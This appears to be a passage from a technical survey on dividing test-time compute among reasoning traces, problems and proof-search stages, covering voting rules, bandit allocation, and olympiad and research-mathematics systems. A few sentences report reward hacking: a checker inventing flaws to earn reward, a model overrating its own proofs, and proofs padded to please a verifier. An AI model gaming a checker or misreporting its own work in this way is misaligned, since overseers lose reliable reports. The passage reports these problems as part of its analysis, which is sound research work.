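When traces run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one, but every trace adds to the total token count. Suppose four traces would run to 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 40,000 tokens. Dropping a short one at the start saves 14% of the tokens and no time. Stopping the long one after 10,000 tokens saves 43% of the tokens and, if speed per token is constant, 75% of the time. This is why Parallel-Probe shortens the longest trace by a larger percentage than it reduces the total token count.

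Running out of GPU memory adds another delay. Each trace needs its own KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens and grows with every new one. If a GPU has room for 800,000 tokens, 64 traces fill it when each reaches 12,500 tokens. The server then suspends some traces and has to restore their caches when others finish. *Hidden States as Early Signals* reports this waiting time separately from generation time for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025 with 64 traces.

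| Method | Waiting | Generating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1,526 s | 1,256 s | 2,782 s |
| Slim-SC (drops similar traces) | 1,155 s | 983 s | 2,138 s |
| DeepConf-low | 263 s | 1,406 s | 1,669 s |
| STEP | 0 s | 1,024 s | 1,024 s |

The full vote spends more than half its time waiting. DeepConf-low generates about half as many tokens as the vote on the HMMT exams but spends longer generating them, because its 16 warm-up traces must finish before the other 48 start. Generation took 680 seconds in the warm-up and 726 seconds in the second stage. A GPU advances many traces together, so running only 16 saves little time. The delay is greater when traces run one after another. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DeepConf-high used 56% fewer tokens than the vote on AIME 2026 with Qwen3.5 but took 80% longer.

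Cutting too many traces can also leave part of the GPU idle, because fewer traces remain to process in parallel. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) calls this hardware starvation. Its method, Gambit, branches from promising traces to keep the GPU busy. On one HMMT problem with 256 traces, the latency of plain sampling roughly tripled when memory was full, while Gambit's rose by about a tenth. Branching can also make correct answers much more common. In one example, 6.2% of 64 ordinary traces were correct, compared with 87.5% of 64 continuations of the top-ranked partial trace. But all 64 continuations share the same beginning, and the paper warns that committing to a single beginning easily leads to confident wrong answers.

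## How many rollouts each problem should get

The allocation rules so far divide N rollouts within a single problem. Someone running a benchmark, or a service that answers many questions, has one budget for the whole set and can vary N between problems.

### The value of one more rollout

If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, coverage after $B$ independent rollouts is $1-(1-p)^B$. One more rollout raises it by

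$$p(1-p)^B$$

which is the chance that the first $B$ fail and the next one succeeds. Suppose three problems with $p$ = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 share 30 rollouts. The table gives the rollouts for each problem under three rules, with the resulting coverage in brackets.

| Problem | Equal division | In proportion to $1-p$ | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$ | 10 (99.9%) | 6 (98.4%) | 6 (98.4%) |
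| $p = 0.1$ | 10 (65.1%) | 11 (68.6%) | 24 (92.0%) |
| $p = 0.001$ | 10 (1.0%) | 13 (1.3%) | 0 (0%) |
| Problems solved on average | 1.66 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Under equal division, four rollouts on the easy problem add only 1.5 points of coverage, and ten on the hardest add 1.0. Moving those 14 rollouts to the middle problem adds 27 points.

As with the candidates for a single problem, the best way to divide rollouts is to assign them one at a time, here always to the problem with the largest $p(1-p)^B$. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, proves that this method finds the exact optimum.

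After every problem has had $B$ rollouts, the gain from one more is largest on a problem that the model solves with probability $p = 1/(B+1)$. After ten rollouts each, for example, an eleventh helps most on a problem that the model solves about 9% of the time. As the budget grows, the largest gain shifts to harder problems. With 300 rollouts for the same three problems, the best division is 10, 47 and 243, with the 243 going to the problem that previously got none.

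A rule that gives harder problems more rollouts can therefore be nearly optimal or nearly useless, depending on the budget. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested two such rules on stored solutions, with an average of 16 rollouts per problem. One gives each problem enough rollouts to reach a target coverage, up to a cap, and the other divides rollouts in proportion to $1-p$. Both rules received the true value of $p$ for every problem. The last two columns show how much of the best division's gain over equal division each rule achieved.

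| Model and benchmark | Average $p$ | Gain from best division | Target coverage | Proportional to $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 0.013 | 8.4 points | 0% | −1% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 0.093 | 7.4 points | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.268 | 6.3 points | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.479 | 7.6 points | 74% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.768 | 1.9 points | 93% | 71% |

Of 221 papers on dividing compute among inputs, Bae found at least 13 whose methods give the hardest inputs the most attempts and have no rule for giving up on them. These papers' own tests mostly use benchmarks where this does little harm.

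In practice, nobody knows $p$ beforehand. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) trains a small model to predict the gain from further samples. Most later methods instead use information from a problem's first few solutions.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which samples one solution at a time and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the two most common answers, and let $\theta$ be the leader's long-run share of the votes that go to either of them. If every value of $\theta$ was equally likely at the start, then after the votes it follows a Beta$(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)$ distribution. Sampling stops when

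$$P(\theta > \tfrac12) = \frac{(v_1+v_2+1)!}{v_1!\,v_2!}\int_{1/2}^{1}\theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta > 0.95$$

or when the number of samples reaches a maximum. For a vote of 5 to 1, the probability is

$$42\int_{1/2}^{1}\theta^5(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 1-\frac{8}{128} = 0.9375$$

which is just short of the threshold, so the model writes another solution. If that one agrees with the leader, the vote is 6 to 1, the probability rises to 0.965 and sampling stops. If it supports the second answer, the probability falls to 0.86. A vote for some third answer leaves it at 0.9375, because the test looks only at the top two. The earliest possible stop is after four solutions that all agree, at 0.969.

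On three sets of school-level word problems, Adaptive-Consistency used an average of 13.8 samples per problem instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%. On GSM8K, with an average of 10 samples per problem, it was about three percentage points more accurate than giving every problem the same number. It does not necessarily save time, because it generates solutions one after another.

Adaptive-Consistency may also exceed a given total number of samples, because the number it uses depends on how many problems it stops sampling early. Nguyen's method, UAB, uses a fixed total. It samples two solutions to every problem, stops on those where the two answers match, and divides the remaining samples evenly among the others. With four problems and 16 samples, for example, the first round uses eight. If the answers differ on two problems, each of those gets four more samples.

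At an average of four samples per problem, UAB improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.8 to 1.8 points over equal division for five models. Adaptive-Consistency, tuned to the same average cost, scored slightly higher than UAB there for two of the five. By 16 samples per problem, UAB no longer had a significant advantage over equal division anywhere.

UAB is meant to maximise $\sum_i [1-(1-p_i)^{B_i}]$, which would give few samples to problems the model has almost no chance of solving. But it estimates $p$ as 1 when the two answers agree and as $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ when they differ, so its estimate is never low enough to identify those problems. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B received 4.8 samples per problem at the hardest level and 3.0 at the easiest, but accuracy did not improve most at the hardest level.

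### Agreement with the model's eventual answer

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *PETS*, choose a different quantity to maximise. If $y^\infty$ is the answer that the model would give most often with unlimited samples, the *self-consistency rate* of a problem with $B$ samples is

$$P(\text{majority answer of } B \text{ samples} = y^\infty)$$

PETS has an offline version, which receives all the problems at once, and an online version, which handles them as they arrive. The offline version keeps a running estimate of how the model's answers to each problem are distributed, and gives the next trace to the problem where it could do most to settle the vote. The online version samples four traces for each problem and looks only at how their answers split, such as 4 (all agree), 3–1 or 2–1–1. It then sets the problem's whole budget at once, based on how quickly votes with that split tend to settle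 on training problems.

Liu and colleagues used the majority answer from 64 traces in place of $y^\infty$. The table shows how many traces the offline version needed to match that answer on all 30 questions of an exam, and how accurate both methods were with that many traces.

| Model and exam | Traces, equal division | Traces, PETS | Accuracy, equal division | Accuracy, PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
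| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 470 | 212 | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 681 | 212 | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 1,133 | 464 | 50.0% | 51.6% |

The online version of PETS is less dependable. On both AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, it needed more traces than equal division for two of the five models. The warm-up also uses a large share of the samples when the budget is small. In Nguyen's test with four samples per problem, the offline version scored 42.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, while equal division scored 47.1%.

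In the last row of the table, PETS reached a perfect self-consistency rate on HMMT 2025, but almost half its answers were wrong. PETS targets the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, and in those cases more traces only make PETS more likely to return it.

Rules that stop on early agreement can also settle on an error that a longer vote would have corrected. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and a single wrong answer 40% of the time. A large vote is almost always right, but the first two samples agree on the wrong answer 16% of the time, and UAB then stops sampling. Adaptive-Consistency stops, at the earliest, after four matching samples, and the first four all give the wrong answer 2.6% of the time. Early agreement is even weaker evidence for reasoning models, which repeat their wrong answers more. Althoubi found that on problems with open-ended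 answers, turning reasoning on cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of what the same model gave without it.

### Dropping problems that are already solved

If solutions can be checked automatically, the system doesn't need several solutions to agree. It can drop a problem once a solution passes and spend the remaining rollouts on the others. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats this as a *bandit* problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown odds. The paper's basic algorithm samples one solution per round for every remaining problem and removes a problem when a solution scores above a threshold.

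They prove that solving all $n$ problems with high probability takes a total budget of the order of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_i} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad n\,\max_i\frac{1}{p_i}$$

for equal division, ignoring logarithms. With 100 problems whose success rates are 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, the first expression is about 519 and the second is 10,000. Equal division has to give every problem as many rollouts as the hardest one needs.

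The gains over equal division are much larger in coverage than in accuracy. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, coverage rose by 10.7 points at an average of 16 rollouts. When PRM scores determined which problems to drop and which solutions to return, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, and equal division needed 1.8 times the compute to match it. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B, the algorithm dropped a problem when enough of its answers agreed. Coverage rose by 10.8 points at an average of 16 rollouts. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, or one question in 30, at an average of 8 rollouts, and equal division needed four times the compute to match it.

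The basic algorithm cannot identify hopeless problems, so it gives them the rollouts freed up by solved ones. Zuo and Zhu tried a variant that prioritises problems with more varied answers. On MATH-500 problems that the one-billion-parameter Llama had failed to solve in 16 attempts, this variant had higher coverage than the basic algorithm. It gave more rollouts to hard but solvable problems than to those the model couldn't solve in 500 attempts. Attempts at the unsolvable problems often ended in incomplete or badly formatted answers, which count as low variety. This signal may not work for stronger models, whose wrong answers are usually well formed.

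Bae's results suggest that information about the problems matters more than the choice of algorithm. When only the number of failures distinguishes the unsolved problems, taking them in turn is optimal, and Zuo and Zhu's basic algorithm does this. With an average of 16 rollouts per problem, it solved 14.1% of the MATH problems for Pythia-1.4B. Bae then used a related model's past success rates on the same problems as starting estimates for Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method. Thompson sampling draws a random success rate for each problem from the current estimates and attempts the problem with the highest draw. With these starting estimates, it solved 26.6%. Without them, it did no better than taking turns.

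This requires earlier runs on the same problems, which benchmark users often have but a service receiving new questions doesn't. Asking strong models to judge difficulty from the problem text helped little, because their ratings predicted which problems are hard for strong models but not which ones Pythia would fail. The checker also has to reject nearly all wrong solutions. If it accepts 5% of them, 56% of the problems the model can't solve are marked as solved and removed from the pool within 16 attempts, and in Bae's tests the gain almost disappeared.

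### Predicting a sufficient number

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OptScale*, calculate how many solutions best-of-N needs before one is likely to score well. Let $F$ be the chance that a single solution scores below a threshold $s_{\min}$. All $N$ fall below it with probability $F^N$, so reaching the threshold with confidence $\alpha$ takes

$$N^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log F} \right\rceil$$

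solutions. At 90% confidence, a problem on which 30% of solutions score above the threshold needs 7, and one on which 5% do needs 45. OptScale estimates $F$ by fitting a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 1, to the PRM scores of an initial sample of about a third of the maximum. One version uses only those scores, and another also has a trained model predict the curve from the problem.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a maximum of 64 solutions, the trained version of OptScale matched best-of-N's 80.0% accuracy on AIME 2024 with 46% fewer tokens. On MATH-500 it used 56% fewer tokens and scored 94.6%, compared with 94.0% for best-of-N. However, best-of-N with only 8 solutions scored 94.8% on MATH-500 with less than a third of OptScale's tokens, so most of the saving on that benchmark came from having set the maximum too high.

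OptScale's formula has the same form as the target-coverage rule that Bae tested, but with the chance of a high score in place of $p$. It therefore gives the most rollouts to problems where high scores are rarest. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AIME 2024, the trained version used nearly its whole budget and solved 13.3% of the problems, the same as best-of-N. On AIME 2025, it stopped after 40% of the tokens, but every answer it returned was wrong.

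### Steering repeated attempts at one problem

*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) adapts compute to each problem, but the problems don't share a budget. The system therefore doesn't move any compute saved on an easy problem to the problems where it would add the most coverage. It makes ten passes over every problem. In each pass, the policy model follows fixed prompts to select reasoning tools (such as a numerical check) and a method: direct generation, best-of-N, beam search or lookahead. PRM scores guide the choice among continuations, and the system selects the solution with the highest average step score. Snell and colleagues also matched the method to the problem, but they based the choice on measured difficulty.

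On MATH-500, the full adaptive system raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 43.8% to 65.4% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 71.2% to 81.4%. Ten direct attempts with PRM selection reached only 44.6% and 72.0%. However, in the paper's ablation, Qwen also scored 81.4% with five ordinary chain-of-thought attempts and PRM selection, so its gain did not require the adaptive choices. Those five attempts took $5.9 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per problem, about 1/22 of the compute used by the fixed setting in Bilal and colleagues' efficiency comparison. On AIME 2024, the adaptive system solved four of the 30 questions and the best fixed setting solved three.

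## Proofs: improving a population of candidates

Majority voting does not work for proofs because they have no short final answer to tally. Comparing their text does not help either, since two correct proofs can have hardly a sentence in common and a wrong proof can differ from a correct one by a single false step. The only way to judge a proof is to read it, which takes compute, but a good reading also locates any error so that the model can repair it. The compute budget for a problem therefore has to cover writing proofs, checking them, repairing them and comparing the best ones.

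The usual tests are the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Both have six problems worth seven points each, for a total of 42.

### How MaxProof divides its budget

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe a search that the AI company MiniMax built around its M3 model. M3 does all four jobs. The company's own account, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, gives these typical settings:

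1. M3 writes 32 proofs independently.
2. It checks each proof four times, and the four results are combined into a score from 0 to 1. It also summarises each proof's idea and main flaw in one sentence.
3. The search picks four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another. It sets aside any proof that is already rated perfect.
4. M3 writes two new versions of each of the four. PATCH repairs the reported errors and keeps the rest, while REWRITE tries a new route. Both prompts include the summaries of other candidates.
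5. M3 checks the eight new proofs, and they join the pool. The search returns to step 3, for at most ten rounds, but stops early once two proofs have passed all their checks.
6. The finalists enter a knockout tournament. M3 compares two proofs at a time, and the majority of three votes decides each match.

A full run produces 112 proofs, 448 checks and, with four finalists, nine tournament votes, so most of the model calls go to checking.

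Mistakes are easier to correct in MaxProof than in beam search, because a proof that isn't selected stays in the pool and can be picked later, and a repair can change any line of a proof.

The search still depends on its checks. According to Engineer's Codex's *Generate, Critique, Repair*, a proof's score is the lowest of its four check results, so a single objection lowers it. Suppose each check independently misses the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time. A flawed proof then passes all four with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. If all 112 proofs are flawed, the chance that at least one passes is 60%, but the chance that two or more pass is 23%. This is why the search waits for two perfect proofs before it stops. Requiring two proofs protects much less if the checks tend to miss the same errors, because the same false lemma can then pass every check in both proofs.

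### What the search added

MaxProof scored 35 of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 of 42 on USAMO 2026. Sawant (2026), summarizing *MaxProof*, reports that M3 scored 27 and 26 without the population search.

The search found full-mark proofs for nine of the twelve problems. It scored zero on IMO Problem 6, where HyperAI's *MaxProof* suggests that the model had no workable approach, and its best proof of USAMO Problem 3 fell just short of full marks. On USAMO Problem 2, the pool held a proof worth six points, but the tournament chose one worth two, according to a further summary of *MaxProof*. Perfect selection would have raised the USAMO score from 36 to 40. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from having better proofs in the pool.

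The contribution of the repair rounds is less clear. MiniMax reports that the first 32 proofs already included full-mark solutions to some problems. Sawant writes that all nine solved problems had a full-mark proof by round 4, but Engineer's Codex puts three of the IMO solutions at rounds 7, 10 and 7, so they can't both be right. If Sawant is right, the system would have solved the same nine problems with a limit of four rounds and 64 proofs.

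MiniMax's account has no ablation at equal budget. A natural one would be to generate 112 proofs independently, check each four times and run the same tournament. The published gains of eight and ten points come from comparing results using up to 112 proofs with results using one.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Seven months earlier, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had scaled up writing and checking together. Its search starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. Each check scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. In each round, the search takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its written checks, preferring those that found a problem. The model writes one repaired proof for each pair, or 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all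 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

If every new proof gets 64 checks, a full run comes to 8,256 proofs and about 528,000 checks. That is 74 times as many proofs as MaxProof's maximum and nearly 1,200 times as many checks.

Subtle errors partly justify running this many checks. If only one check in ten detects an error, the flawed proof passes four checks 66% of the time but passes all 64 only 0.1% of the time. More checks also reject more correct proofs. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, a correct proof passes four checks 96% of the time but all 64 only 53% of the time.

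The checks help repair a proof only if the errors they describe exist. A model trained just to predict the right score can earn its reward by inventing a flaw in a proof that is wrong for another reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge the written criticism, which raised its average quality from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 without making the scores less accurate. They also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, so they rewarded honest self-assessment in training.

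The team tested repair separately on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, running 32 independent threads per problem. The average proof improved substantially as the limit on successive versions rose from one to eight, partly because a hard proof may not fit into a single attempt of 128,000 tokens. The team's own verifier graded these proofs, whereas human experts graded the contest results, so some of the improvement here may only be in how well the proofs satisfy that verifier.

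DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems on IMO 2025 and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. It failed on these problems because it couldn't write a correct proof, which was not the reason for MaxProof's mistake on USAMO Problem 2.

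Two later systems give context for these scores. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) tests SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies DeepSeekMath-V2's search to an NVIDIA model, starting with 128 proofs.

| System | IMO 2025, one attempt | IMO 2025, search | USAMO 2026, one attempt | USAMO 2026, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
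| DeepSeekMath-V2 | – | 35 | – | – |
| MaxProof | 27 | 35 | 26 | 36 |
| SU-01 | 21 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | – | 35 | – | 41 |

All four systems scored 35 on IMO 2025, despite very different compute budgets. DeepSeekMath-V2, MaxProof and SU-01 each got full marks on the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Search made up for a weak first attempt when the model could get close to a proof, but generating thousands of proofs and running hundreds of thousands of checks didn't produce a missing idea. The scores in the table can't be used to rank the search methods, because each one ran on a different model.

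### When checking is the weak point

Small verifiers are only slightly better than random choice at picking correct proofs. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a four-billion-parameter verifier picked a correct proof from 16 candidates per problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. A second verifier of the same size, trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, reached 33.2%. It accepted about 79% of all proofs although only 30% were correct, so its approval was almost no evidence that a proof was correct.

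One remedy is to accept a proof only if every check accepts it. DeepSeekMath-V2 requires this before it stops, and the verification system in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) applies the same rule to eight separate checks. But this removes only errors that vary from one check to the next.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which officially entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. A separate jury of models largely agreed with the search's own verifier throughout the run, and the paper attributes one error to a blind spot that model-based verifiers share. More checks by similar models would probably have missed it too. The search also stopped improving before the 4.5-hour deadline, so more time within the contest would not have helped much either.

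As MiniMax trained M3's predecessor against a checker, it found that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low independent score rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The proofs also became about three times as long and filled up with standard headings. A repair loop may have the same problem because it also revises proofs until the checker accepts them, although it doesn't change the model's weights.

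### Sharing notes between attempts

MaxProof passes one-sentence summaries between candidates. Recycling Search Experience (RSE), the method from *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, builds its search around this kind of sharing by storing lemmas and dead ends between batches. Wang and colleagues tested RSE on problems with short answers, so its value for proofs has to be extrapolated from those results.

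A simple model from the paper shows why sharing could matter so much for proofs. Suppose that a solution needs $L$ intermediate results, and that each rollout finds each of them independently with probability $p$. Independent sampling succeeds only if a single rollout finds all of them. With shared notes, each result has to turn up only once in any rollout:

$$P_{\text{independent}} = 1-(1-p^L)^N, \qquad P_{\text{shared}} = \left(1-(1-p)^N\right)^L$$

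With five results, $p = 0.3$ and 16 rollouts, the first formula gives 3.8% and the second gives 98%. The model favors sharing because it assumes that every note is true, no later rollout loses a result, and finding one result is no harder before the others are known.

The measured gains are smaller but still large. Four batches of 32 rollouts use as many rollouts as a majority vote over 128. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the average single attempt in RSE's last batch beat that vote on HMMT 2025. It also beat the vote by 5.5 percentage points on HMMT 2024, 4.0 on IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems with short answers) and 11.4 on 100 hard mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across three models and four benchmarks, RSE beat the vote in 11 of 12 comparisons, losing only with Phi-4-reasoning on IMO-AnswerBench, where it scored 42.3% to the vote's 46.0%.

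RSE and independent sampling process different numbers of tokens even with the same number of rollouts. Going by the published token counts for HMMT 2025, RSE writes about 65,000 tokens for each of the 32 parallel slots, including the notes, compared with 93,000 for four independent attempts. But RSE also reads the earlier attempts and the notes, which adds at least 75,000 tokens, so it processes about 50% more tokens in total. More independent samples would be unlikely to close the accuracy gap, because voting hardly improved with more rollouts, and DeepConf, the confidence filter, reached 80.5% on HMMT 2025 with 512 rollouts, against 83.9% for RSE with 128. Part of RSE's gain arose because first-batch attempts often reached the length limit, while the notes made later attempts short enough to finish.

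The danger is that a false lemma enters the notes and every later rollout builds on it. Independent attempts can make the same mistake too, but one attempt's mistake can't cause another's. Wang and colleagues bound the damage by assuming the worst, namely that one harmful note ruins everything after it. If each rollout adds such a note with probability at most $\eta$, the chance of success is at least

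$$P_{\text{shared}} - N\eta$$

In the example above, $\eta = 1\%$ lowers the guarantee from 98% to 82%. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, the guarantee falls to 36%, because each additional rollout could contaminate the notes.

Actual notes did less harm than that. In a one-round test on HMMT 2024, accuracy was 71.9% with the notes the model had extracted and 73.8% when the researchers removed the invalid ones. However, an average over a contest can hide a few problems on which a false note led all 32 rollouts to wrong answers. A vote over the final batch is also weaker evidence than a vote over independent attempts, because every attempt in the batch was given the same notes.

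The amount of information in the notes seems to matter. PaCoRe, a rival method, gives each new attempt the earlier final answers instead of lemmas. The model's reasoning on HMMT 2025 then shrank from about 22,000 tokens to about 2,000, as it mostly checked the answers it had received, and accuracy on the hardest problems stopped improving. Attempts in later RSE batches still used about 10,000 tokens.

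Removing duplicate lemmas had little effect on accuracy. When duplicates were kept, the store of lemmas was about five times as large after three rounds, and accuracy was 1.1 points lower on HMMT 2024 and 0.5 points higher on HMMT 2025.

### Research mathematics in 2026

Contest searches use their compute on a few problems that are known to have solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an unreleased model. OpenAI said that a single agent with a single prompt had produced most of them, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) gives the share as "almost all".

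OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It points to a public repository for compute estimates, statistics on the problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts per problem or mention whether the agent sampled in parallel internally. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count about 4,000 attempted problems and very roughly estimate 1 to 20 million tokens per result. They note that one of the most important results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, came from outside the standard procedure.

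The three-hour figure covers only the time spent on a success. If the failures took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of Pro thinking for each result it published. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, also leaves out failures when it puts the cost of the tokens needed to find its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) reads this as the price of each solution and points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

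For a conjecture proved in July, OpenAI's published prompt told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 parallel agents, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. For some answers in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), people chose the best of a few attempts.

The largest run produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at the same time, 130 billion output tokens and a solution after 88 hours. The division of work resembles several of the rules for contest problems at a much larger scale:

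- Separate groups of agents received different versions of the problem, some to prove and some to disprove, much as separate search trees reserve a budget for each starting point.
- After some time, OpenAI collected the most useful findings from each group and passed them on to others, as RSE does between batches.
- When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes.

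People made at least some of these decisions during the run, and OpenAI switched to a further trained version of the model partway through. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used across all the problems in that effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

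These disclosures show that a strong enough model can settle hundreds of open problems without an elaborate search on each one, but not that one agent is the best use of the compute or that Navier–Stokes needed 10,000 agents. The two efforts differed in their problems, in how far the model had been trained and in how much people intervened, and OpenAI published no run that gave the same model the same budget but divided it differently. If failed attempts used as many tokens as successful ones, the estimate by Leech and colleagues implies that the 4,000 October problems took between 4 and 80 billion tokens in total, less than Navier–Stokes alone. Nobody has reported what 10,000 agents would have found in the same 88 hours without exchanging messages.
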